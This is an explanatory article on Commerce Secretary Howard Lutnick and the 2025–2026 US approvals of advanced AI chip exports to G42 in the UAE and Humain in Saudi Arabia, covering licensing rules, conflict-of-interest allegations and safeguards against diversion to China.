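# Howard Lutnick and the 2025 Gulf AI chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

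## What was agreed in the Gulf in May 2025?

The 2025 Gulf AI chip deals are agreements that the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and several American technology companies announced during President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf that May. Two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh, would build very large data centres and fill them with American chips for training and running AI models. Humain announced its deals with the chip designers Nvidia and AMD on 13 May. Two days later, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

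Even with these agreements, companies needed permission from the Department of Commerce to ship the best AI chips to the Gulf, because US law treats them as sensitive technology. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, promoted the deals in public while running the department that had to approve the exports.

According to his official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick ran the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald before he entered government, and he co-chaired Trump's transition team in 2024. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 45. The Miller Center's *Howard Lutnick* gives 21 February 2025 as the date he took the oath, less than three months before Trump flew to Riyadh. He still holds the post, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has announced that he will testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December 2026. The post put him in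 charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to ExecutiveGov's *Howard Lutnick Confirmed as Commerce Secretary*. BIS writes the department's export rules and grants export licences.

### Why the chips needed a licence

An export licence is government permission, often with conditions, to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, briefly summarises the law behind these licences in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over sensitive exports and directs him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. The department keeps the list of controlled items, decides when an exporter needs a licence and investigates violations. Its authority still applies after an item leaves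 the United States, so a company may need a licence to send a controlled chip from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to someone else in the same country.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends heavily on its destination, so BIS sorts countries into Country Groups. Exporters can send many items to countries in A:5, a favoured group, under standing exceptions without applying each time. The D groups carry restrictions. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. D:3 concerns chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 concerns missile technology. In May 2025 the UAE was in both D:3 and D:4, according to Covington, another law firm.

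BIS used a missile list to help define which countries its chip controls covered. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, a Bloomberg article from the first day of Trump's tour. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries, including the UAE, because officials feared that China could get the chips through intermediaries. Under the extended controls, exporters needed a licence to send the chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country also belonged to A:5 or a neighbouring group, A:6. Saudi Arabia also wanted relief, and Hawkins and colleagues reported that Washington was considering a separate agreement to give the kingdom more access.

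In its last days in office, the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also put a new control on the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of certain advanced AI models. To soften these requirements, BIS added new exceptions and an easier route for approved data centres in destinations that raised no security concerns. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

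They never had to, because on 13 May, two days before the deadline and on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS complained that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. A regulation to formalise the rescission would follow, and a replacement rule some time after that.

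The AI Diffusion Rule was not legally rescinded in May 2025, although many accounts say it was. Commerce issued two versions of its press release, and GAO noted that the department had "announced" a rescission in one but only "initiated" it in the other. The department's lawyers told GAO in January 2026 that the rule was still in the federal rulebook. In May 2026, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. In July 2026 Covington still described the AI Diffusion Rule as not yet rescinded.

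The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of the old rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept a few pieces, including an exception for chip manufacturing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting of the new rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so Lutnick's department did not write this one either.

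The May 2025 announcement rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule lifted the limits that the rule would have placed on Gulf buyers, which mattered a great deal for the size of the deals. However, BIS continued to enforce the 2023 controls. The UAE was still in Country Group D:4, and advanced chips bound for Abu Dhabi still needed a licence.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The main public document on the Emirati deal is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE–US AI Campus is to cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which would make it the largest such site outside the United States. Builders measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to supply the power. The department described the May event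 as the groundbreaking for the first stage, a 1-gigawatt data centre. The location was part of the sales pitch because nearly half of the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for a data centre there to answer them quickly.

G42 builds the campus, and American companies operate the data centres. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In his statement that day, Lutnick stressed the American companies' role and the promise of "strong security guarantees" against diversion, the passing of chips to buyers or countries that US rules forbid. The two governments reserved the computing power for US "hyperscalers" (the few companies that run very large cloud services) and approved cloud providers.

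A week later the companies gave details of the site's first big project, Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), published on the Emirati president's website, names G42 as the builder and OpenAI and the software company Oracle as the operators. Nvidia supplies its Blackwell GB300 systems, Cisco provides networking and security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

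The UAE also pledged to invest in the United States, and people usually describe this pledge as matching its investment at home. According to the White House's announcement of the deal in May 2025, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described "dual investments" in the Abu Dhabi cluster and, with Emirati money, in OpenAI's American data centres. The UAE's ambassador in Washington used the same phrase in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). Neither statement gave an amount or a ratio. The well-known figure of $1.4 trillion comes from a separate pledge, which the UAE made in March 2025 during Sheikh Tahnoon's visit to Washington and which covers American technology, energy and infrastructure in general.

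The widely quoted chip numbers come from press reports, not the official announcements. Hawkins and colleagues, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Their sources also said that the terms were still being negotiated and could change. The same report placed David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, at the centre of the talks, so Lutnick may not deserve all the credit or blame for the numbers.

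According to the same report, G42 could end up with computing capabilities equal to between 1 million and 1.5 million H100s, around four times what it could have bought under the AI Diffusion Rule. But G42's share, a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, comes to only 300,000 chips over three years. The gap is largely due to the units, because the H100 is an older Nvidia chip used here as a measure of computing power. The reporters did not give the conversion, but the figures match if each newer chip counts as between three and five H100s. They would also match if the deal's "lifetime" ran beyond 2027.

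G42's share is also a little hard to reconcile with the official description of the campus. If the computing power there is only for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, then either G42 is an approved provider or its chips are going somewhere else. Commerce did not name the providers.

### Humain's deals with Nvidia and AMD

Humain, a subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, was newly created when Trump landed in Riyadh. It announced two large chip partnerships that same day.

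The announcement from NVIDIA (2025) gives a firmer number, 18,000 GB300s for a first-phase supercomputer. Over five years, Humain plans data centres with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, running on "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The first phase is less than a tenth of that total, and the companies gave no dates or quantities for individual later phases.

AMD (2025) announced that it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, but gave no chip count. The $10 billion is the two companies' combined investment, not an order for AMD's chips or AMD's money alone, and AMD did not disclose how they would split it. Humain is responsible for the data centres, the power and the fibre connections, while AMD provides the chips and the software that runs on them. Some of the capacity may be outside Saudi Arabia,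 because AMD described a network of computing centres "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States".

The two deals may add up to a gigawatt, but neither company explained how its 500 megawatts related to the other's.

### What the parties signed and what they left unpublished

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a signing ceremony in Abu Dhabi, Combs reported in *UAE-US AI Campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi*. The two governments have disclosed little about the agreement behind it, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is four paragraphs long. Its most definite commitment is to set up a working group within 30 days. The United States would also "facilitate" cooperation, including the first gigawatt of the campus, and the two governments would make it easier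 for Emirati funds to invest in America. The document doesn't specify a number of chips, and its security terms amount to a reference to "robust US security standards".

Stargate UAE was based on a memorandum of understanding, which normally records the signatories' intentions without obliging anyone to buy anything. Cisco signed it with G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. G42 agreed to pay for the buildings. Only the first 200 megawatts had a completion date, and the partners had not finalised the remaining 800, the blog also reported.

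The Saudi deals are agreements between companies, but they mostly set out plans. Both chip makers attached the standard legal warning that their forward-looking statements might not come true. AMD listed export regulations and licensing requirements among the reasons, and in the warning it changed its 500 megawatts to "up to 500 megawatts". Neither company announced that it had a licence for the chips.

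The two governments circulated different accounts of the Abu Dhabi event. In the American version, Lutnick hails "today's agreement" and mentions the security guarantees. In the Emirati state news agency's version, which the UAE Embassy in Washington posted as *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), he hails "the announcement of the campus". That version omits the sentence about security guarantees and the one in which the UAE commits itself to stringent measures against diversion. These are the passages that the deal's critics in Washington cared about most, though there may be an innocent explanation for the omissions, such as the use of an earlier draft.

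Neither government's announcements included the annual ceiling of 500,000 chips, G42's one-fifth share, or the conditions a cloud provider must meet to win approval. Ambassador Al Otaiba wrote of a "Regulated Technology Environment" with audits and oversight by both governments, but his statement only outlined it and did not include the security protocols.

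## How were the exports approved, and what did Lutnick ask for in return?

The chips were not shipped for months after the May 2025 announcements, reportedly in part because of Lutnick. The UAE had promised to match its data centres at home with investment in the United States, and Lutnick wanted it to finalise those investments before he approved Nvidia's export licences, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The delay frustrated Huang and several administration officials, according to the same report.

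The people involved disagreed about who was to blame for the delay. Some complained privately that Lutnick was slowing things down, while others blamed the Emiratis for being slow to commit their money. An Nvidia executive reportedly had no concerns about the deal, but the UAE's ties to China still worried some in Washington. White House spokesperson Kush Desai said that Lutnick and David Sacks, the AI adviser, were both "working diligently to get deals done on behalf of the American people".

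It is also unclear what would have satisfied Lutnick. Tom's Hardware described the bargain as up to a billion dollars of Emirati investment for a billion dollars' worth of chips. Those figures are much too small to be totals, since the first licences alone were worth several billion dollars. They make more sense as a ratio of one dollar invested for every dollar of chips. But the White House described the promise in terms of data centres rather than dollars.

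The condition made some sense, because Washington would have less leverage over Emirati investment once the chips were in Abu Dhabi. But it did nothing to keep the chips away from China, which was the original reason for requiring licences. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of the later approvals, also reports that Commerce authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges. It adds that concerns elsewhere in the government slowed exports too, so Lutnick's demand was probably not the only cause of the delay.

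### The licences of autumn 2025

American companies got their licences first. Commerce approved Microsoft's in September 2025, and the company announced them on 3 November, according to *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. The licences allowed Microsoft to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, including GB300s, to data centres in the UAE, where it already had more than 21,000 under licences from the Biden administration. Microsoft may have counted in equivalents of the A100, a much older Nvidia chip, in which case the number of new chips is far smaller.

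In October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE. That total may include Microsoft's licences. The exports never stalled completely, and the delay lasted longest for G42.

Trump seemed to rule out such sales that autumn. Asked about China in an interview that CBS broadcast the day before Microsoft's announcement, he said of Nvidia's most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States".

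On 19 November 2025, seventeen days after the broadcast, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain. Each company could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department attached security and reporting requirements but did not publish them. The statement includes no investment condition, so if Lutnick obtained a firm commitment in exchange, he did not announce it there.

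The approvals were far smaller than the widely quoted numbers, though how much smaller depends on what Commerce meant by a GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a unit that joins two Blackwell processors to a conventional one, but people also use it for a single Blackwell processor. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) refers to "35,000 GB300 processors", which suggests single processors. If Commerce was counting the paired units, each company could buy 70,000 Blackwell processors, and the approved share of the chips originally promised would double, assuming those promises counted single processors.

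| Promise or reported plan | Chips | Approved share, if 35,000 means single processors | Approved share, if each GB300 holds two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole UAE, per year | 500,000 | 7% | 14% |
| G42, per year | 100,000 | 35% | 70% |
| Humain, over three years | 600,000 | 6% | 12% |

The power figures are also inconclusive. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or about 2.9 kilowatts each, which is plausible for one processor with its share of cooling and networking. But G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That would be 5.7 kilowatts per chip, closer to what a pair of processors would need. Chips that Oracle or other American companies bought under their own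 licences could also explain the difference.

The 7% figure makes the approval look smaller than it was. The reported ceiling of 500,000 included the American companies' share, so the chips for Microsoft and Oracle also count towards it. It is fairer to compare the approval with G42's own share. For Humain, the best comparison may be with the 18,000 GB300s that Nvidia announced in May for Humain's first supercomputer, because both numbers are given in GB300s. The November approval covered almost twice the number announced for that first phase.

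Just Security reports that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services are reportedly using them. Humain also has AMD hardware. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported the companies' announcement in August that AMD systems in Saudi Arabia were live and serving Humain's customers. Commerce had defined the amount it approved as an "equivalent" in Nvidia chips, so the AMD systems may have counted toward the same allowance.

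G42 waited longer for its chips. In May 2026, a year after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed that the first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. He did not say how many chips were in it. As far as Just Security could establish, G42 had received no more chips when Commerce changed the rules in July.

### The July 2026 rule

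The Commerce Department largely stopped deciding chip exports to the UAE case by case on 10 July 2026, when a new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect. The government published the rule in the Federal Register four days later.

BIS first moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. On its own, this would have ended the chip licence requirement for almost every buyer in the country, because the 2023 controls exempted countries in A:5. But BIS kept the requirement specifically for the UAE and then exempted a list of approved recipients.

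Covington noted that BIS kept requiring licences for the most powerful chips by relying on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, though it was not otherwise enforcing the rule.

The approved list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42.
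- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

All of them can receive advanced AI chips without a licence if the final recipient and every end user of the shipment are on the list. The government agencies and the American companies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing exception that covers many military, satellite and industrial goods. G42 and Core42 cannot use that exception, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out, so for them the rule covers only computing equipment. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone.

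Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. The rule requires him to consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, but he need not consult the Pentagon. Lutnick no longer has to approve each shipment to G42, but he decides which other companies get the same treatment.

MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, is not on the list and still needs licences. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE, but it set no deadline and did not guarantee approval.

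The rule does not cap the number of chips or require investment, so it removed much of the leverage that Lutnick had reportedly used in 2025. In the paperwork section, BIS classed the rule as "not significant" and estimated that it would spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours and $950.

However, G42's and Core42's places on the list expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explained that if the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. Lutnick or his successor could approve them again even if they remain Emirati. The rule does not define a US company, so registering in America might be enough, or BIS might insist on American majority ownership.

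Emirati officials have reportedly promised the second of these, a G42 "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to TNW, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new company based in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 would not comment. American investors do not control G42, though Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake are already shareholders. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat.

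The July rule applies only to the UAE, and no comparable rule has appeared for Saudi Arabia. Just Security expected the Saudis, the Israelis and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in November 2026. Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025, but it now has much less access to American chips than G42 does.

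### Investment, the Iran war and the crypto stake

Investment is the explanation closest to what Lutnick reportedly asked for. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it noted that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, told Bloomberg that month that the country was ahead of schedule on its wider $1.4 trillion pledge. Neither statement gave the amount invested so far. The rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion", which almost certainly includes pledges, since the UAE's annual output is only about $540 billion. The promise may well have helped the UAE, but reaffirming it in 2026 falls short of the finalised investments Lutnick reportedly demanded in 2025.

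The war with Iran better explains the timing of the July rule. BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the US campaign against Iran. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, approached the White House directly after the war began. The war would also explain why the rule covers drones and other military goods as well as chips. But it cannot explain the 2025 licences, which Commerce granted before the fighting started.

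Sheikh Tahnoon backed the purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with the sheikh agreed to pay about half a billion dollars for the stake. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. The fullest account of the deal is *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee that draws heavily on press investigations.

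In May 2025 World Liberty announced a second transaction, in which MGX would invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using USD1, World Liberty's new dollar-pegged cryptocurrency. This gave USD1 a large amount of business soon after its launch.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July rule a "corrupt deal" on the day it took effect. She wanted Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify about it, according to a CNBC story, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). On 5 August she sent Lutnick a letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. In it, Warren raises the concern that the president's business interests may have influenced Lutnick's department. She does not accuse Lutnick of having a stake in World Liberty.

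In the letter, Warren asked seven questions, mostly about what analysis Commerce had done before it upgraded the UAE and whether other departments had objected. She also asked why the UAE was in A:5. By her account, every other country in the group belongs to at least one of the international agreements through which governments coordinate export controls, and the UAE belongs to none. In the rule's table, the UAE has a mark under A:5 but none under the four agreements, which supports her claim about the UAE. This makes the upgrade unusual but doesn't show why Commerce made it.

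The most direct official reply to the crypto charge came at a congressional hearing in February 2026, before the July rule, when Democrats raised the World Liberty stake with Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state. He said the question assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and that this was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips, TNW reports. In giving its reasons for the July rule, Commerce cited the defence partnership, the war and the May 2025 agreement but did not address the stake. When the White House defended Lutnick during the 2025 stall, it addressed the pace of the deals, not the stake.

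The Emirati side has mostly argued about security, which does not answer a question about money. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the upgrade would strengthen AI security and objected to "inaccurate" commentary.

Helberg's reply works fairly well for the approvals of November 2025. Humain got the same allowance as G42 on the same day, and the Democrats' report describes no Saudi investment in World Liberty. G42 also waited ten months after the stake purchase and then got well under the 100,000 chips a year it had sought. The Democrats list ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE after the purchase, but they leave out this delay. Their list includes the announced end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a change that also helped dozens of other countries.

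The reply is less convincing for July 2026, because a general wish to export chips cannot explain why the UAE received much better terms than Saudi Arabia. The UAE's support in the war, the financial relationship, or both might explain it. The order of events is consistent with an exchange of favours but does not prove one, and according to TNW there has been no finding of improper conduct against anyone involved. CNBC noted that nothing in the rule showed that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it, but a published rule is unlikely to contain such evidence. The internal analyses that Warren requested would be more useful, and she can ask Lutnick about them when he appears before her committee on 17 December.

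## Would Lutnick's safeguards keep the chips and their computing power from China?

A Chinese company could benefit from the Gulf's chips in several ways. It could have someone ship them to China, rent them over a network while they stay in Abu Dhabi (known as remote access), or steal the weights of an American AI model running there and run a copy at home. These risks need different safeguards. For example, an inspector would notice if a rack of chips were missing, but not if a Chinese customer were logging in.

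### What Lutnick promised

On 15 May 2025, Lutnick promised "strong security guarantees" without giving details. Within days, he wrote on X that any advanced data centre in the UAE or elsewhere abroad would have to use "US government-approved Data Centre operators and cloud service providers", according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. He gave Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as examples.

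On 4 June 2025 Lutnick told a Senate appropriations subcommittee that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service that used it. "So we control it while it's over there," he told Senator Chris Coons, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*.

Later in the hearing Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to send Congress the text of the Emirati agreement, with its side letters and security annexes, before Commerce issued any licences. Lutnick offered to go over it with him privately but said sending it was up to the State Department. Van Hollen pointed out that the Republican-led House committee on China had wanted Congress and the intelligence agencies to vet a much smaller deal, between Microsoft and G42. Lutnick replied that the whole administration had discussed the new agreement, and that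 it was "not a legally-binding commitment" but a framework.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the word "guarantees". If the agreement was not binding, any enforceable security terms were most likely in the export licences, whose conditions Commerce has not published.

The requirement for American operators has also weakened. All six companies that Lutnick named are on the July 2026 list of approved recipients, but so are G42, Core42 and the UAE's government agencies. The rule does not require an American company to run the Emirati recipients' data centres. Stargate UAE would still meet Lutnick's condition because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, but a data centre that G42 ran for itself would not.

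### G42's history with China

Until about 2024, G42 built its data centres with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that Washington has sanctioned. G42's investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). G42 then began removing the Chinese hardware and selling the shares to get American technology. Microsoft's investment in G42 that year came with an assurance agreement in which both companies made security commitments to the American and Emirati governments.

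Some in Congress doubt that the break was complete. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite reporting that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a milder version of this point in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). He supported the deal but noted that Lunate, a fund linked to the Emirati state, now managed G42's former China fund. The move took the Chinese investments off G42's books but left them with another company close to the same government. Moolenaar wanted Washington to require Emirati funds to stay out of Chinese AI and chip companies.

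The most serious allegation is that G42 provided technology to Huawei that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported this in October 2025, citing US intelligence from 2022. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's account of the report. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", Il Foglio reports.

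The public knows about this intelligence only through unnamed sources, and the accounts differ on whose technology was involved, which matters for export controls. The Senate Democrats describe it as American, while Middle East Eye describes it as G42's. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that American officials were still weighing in July 2025 whether to sell chips directly to G42. The alleged transfer would help explain their hesitation, even though it came before G42 turned away from Chinese suppliers.

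### What the July 2026 rule changed

Just Security argues that the rule that ended licences for approved buyers in the UAE also ended the security conditions attached to those licences. The published text supports this reading. Moolenaar had asked Lutnick for location checks on chips, a ban on access by Chinese companies and nationals, and tamper-evident cameras in overseas data centres, but the rule includes none of these. However, the criticism applies only to the UAE. Humain still needs licences, so Commerce can attach conditions to chips bound for Saudi Arabia.

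Some controls remain even for approved buyers. Under the Federal Register notice, a place on the list does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licences for certain dangerous uses, including military ones, and for certain users. BIS also confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). G42 therefore needs a licence to hand its chips to a Chinese company's office in Abu Dhabi.

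BIS can also withdraw the privileges. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) points out that the United States can revise the whole arrangement at any time because it is administrative. G42 has a particular reason to follow the rules before April 2027, when its approval is due to expire.

These are real constraints, but they mostly work after the chips have shipped. Without licence applications, BIS loses the advance notice they provide and has to discover violations itself, by which time the chips may be gone.

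The administration ignored security warnings from the Commerce Department's career staff, according to three former officials and two other people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. One source told Politico that the UAE was by far the main diversion point for sensitive American technology in the Middle East. Senator Warren cited the warnings in her August letter to Lutnick. Without the internal analyses she requested, outsiders can't tell whether the staff had evidence about AI chips in particular or were judging from the UAE's general record.

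Combs reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes such criticism. He may be right, but he runs one of the two Emirati companies that gained most from the rule. G42 could make his case much more convincing by publishing its security terms.

### Shipping the chips to China

David Sacks thought diversion was an easy problem. In May 2025 he wrote that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would deal with it, because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", The National reported. A full rack of Nvidia's Blackwell systems weighs more than a ton, and an inspector can count the racks in a data centre.

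This argument is good for a large, well-known site like the Abu Dhabi campus, but weaker for chips that disappear before they arrive or that someone removes from the racks. According to Combs in *UAE chip deal*, the AI company Anthropic had described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as fanciful. But if the processors are small enough to carry, smugglers don't need to move a whole rack.

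Inspections and reporting are the main safeguards against onward shipment. BIS has an export control presence in the UAE and works with local authorities to watch for illicit buyers, according to the Federal Register notice. The notice does not state how many officers there are or how often they visit data centres. Moolenaar's proposed location checks would help between visits. Advanced chips would report the city or state they were in, and manufacturers would have to tell Commerce if anyone tampered with them or diverted them to China.

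G42's own safeguard is its Regulated Technology Environment. When Commerce approved its chips in November 2025, G42 (2025) announced that this "technology and compliance framework" would govern their use and had approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines. The announcement has no technical detail and does not cover who checks the chips, how G42 screens its customers or what happens after a breach.

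There is no publicly documented case of chips from the 2025 Gulf deals reaching China. Warren's letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, describes the UAE's long history as a hub for the illicit trade in controlled technology but identifies no diverted chips from these deals, though she would have had every reason to mention one. This is only mildly reassuring, since Humain and G42 have had their chips for about a year at most.

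### Renting the chips from China

Counting the racks does not show who is using them. Il Foglio points out that a Chinese company does not need to import the latest chips if it can lease their computing power from an Emirati data centre. Partly for this reason, Chris McGuire, who led the Biden White House's policy on chip exports, called the UAE's planned data centres "a back door for China".

The safeguard here is customer screening, and Lutnick's insistence on American operators makes the most sense here because an American cloud company controls the accounts on its service and answers to American regulators. But it will turn away Chinese customers only if a rule or contract requires it to.

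The UAE deal's limits on Chinese remote access were in the export licences, according to Just Security, so they lapsed for approved buyers in July 2026. The July rule requires every end user of a shipment to be on the approved list, but US export rules generally define an end user as the person abroad who receives and uses the item. A customer who rents a chip remotely never receives it, so the list probably did not stop G42 from serving Chinese companies.

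The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. BIS put the new control in part 744, which the UAE's approved list does not override, so it should apply to both G42 and the American companies.

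The limit is fairly tight. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. If a newer chip counts as three to five H100s, the limit is 150 to 250 of them, less than 1% of the 35,000 that Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked data centres. The limit also covers chips already in place, and operators that were serving Chinese customers above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

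Chinese companies can still legally rent computing power below the limit, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The rule also depends on what the operator knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres to check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, but a well-disguised front company could still get through. BIS has threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which should worry the UAE because its status has only just been upgraded.

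This is the strongest published safeguard against remote access, but Lutnick can't take much credit for it, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says other parts of the government wrote the rule.

### Stealing a model

A data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run it. If OpenAI serves its best models from Abu Dhabi, their weights will have to be there too, at least while the models are running. A thief could copy them without moving any chips or opening a customer account, so inspections and customer screening would not help much. The relevant safeguards are computer security, physical security and careful vetting of staff.

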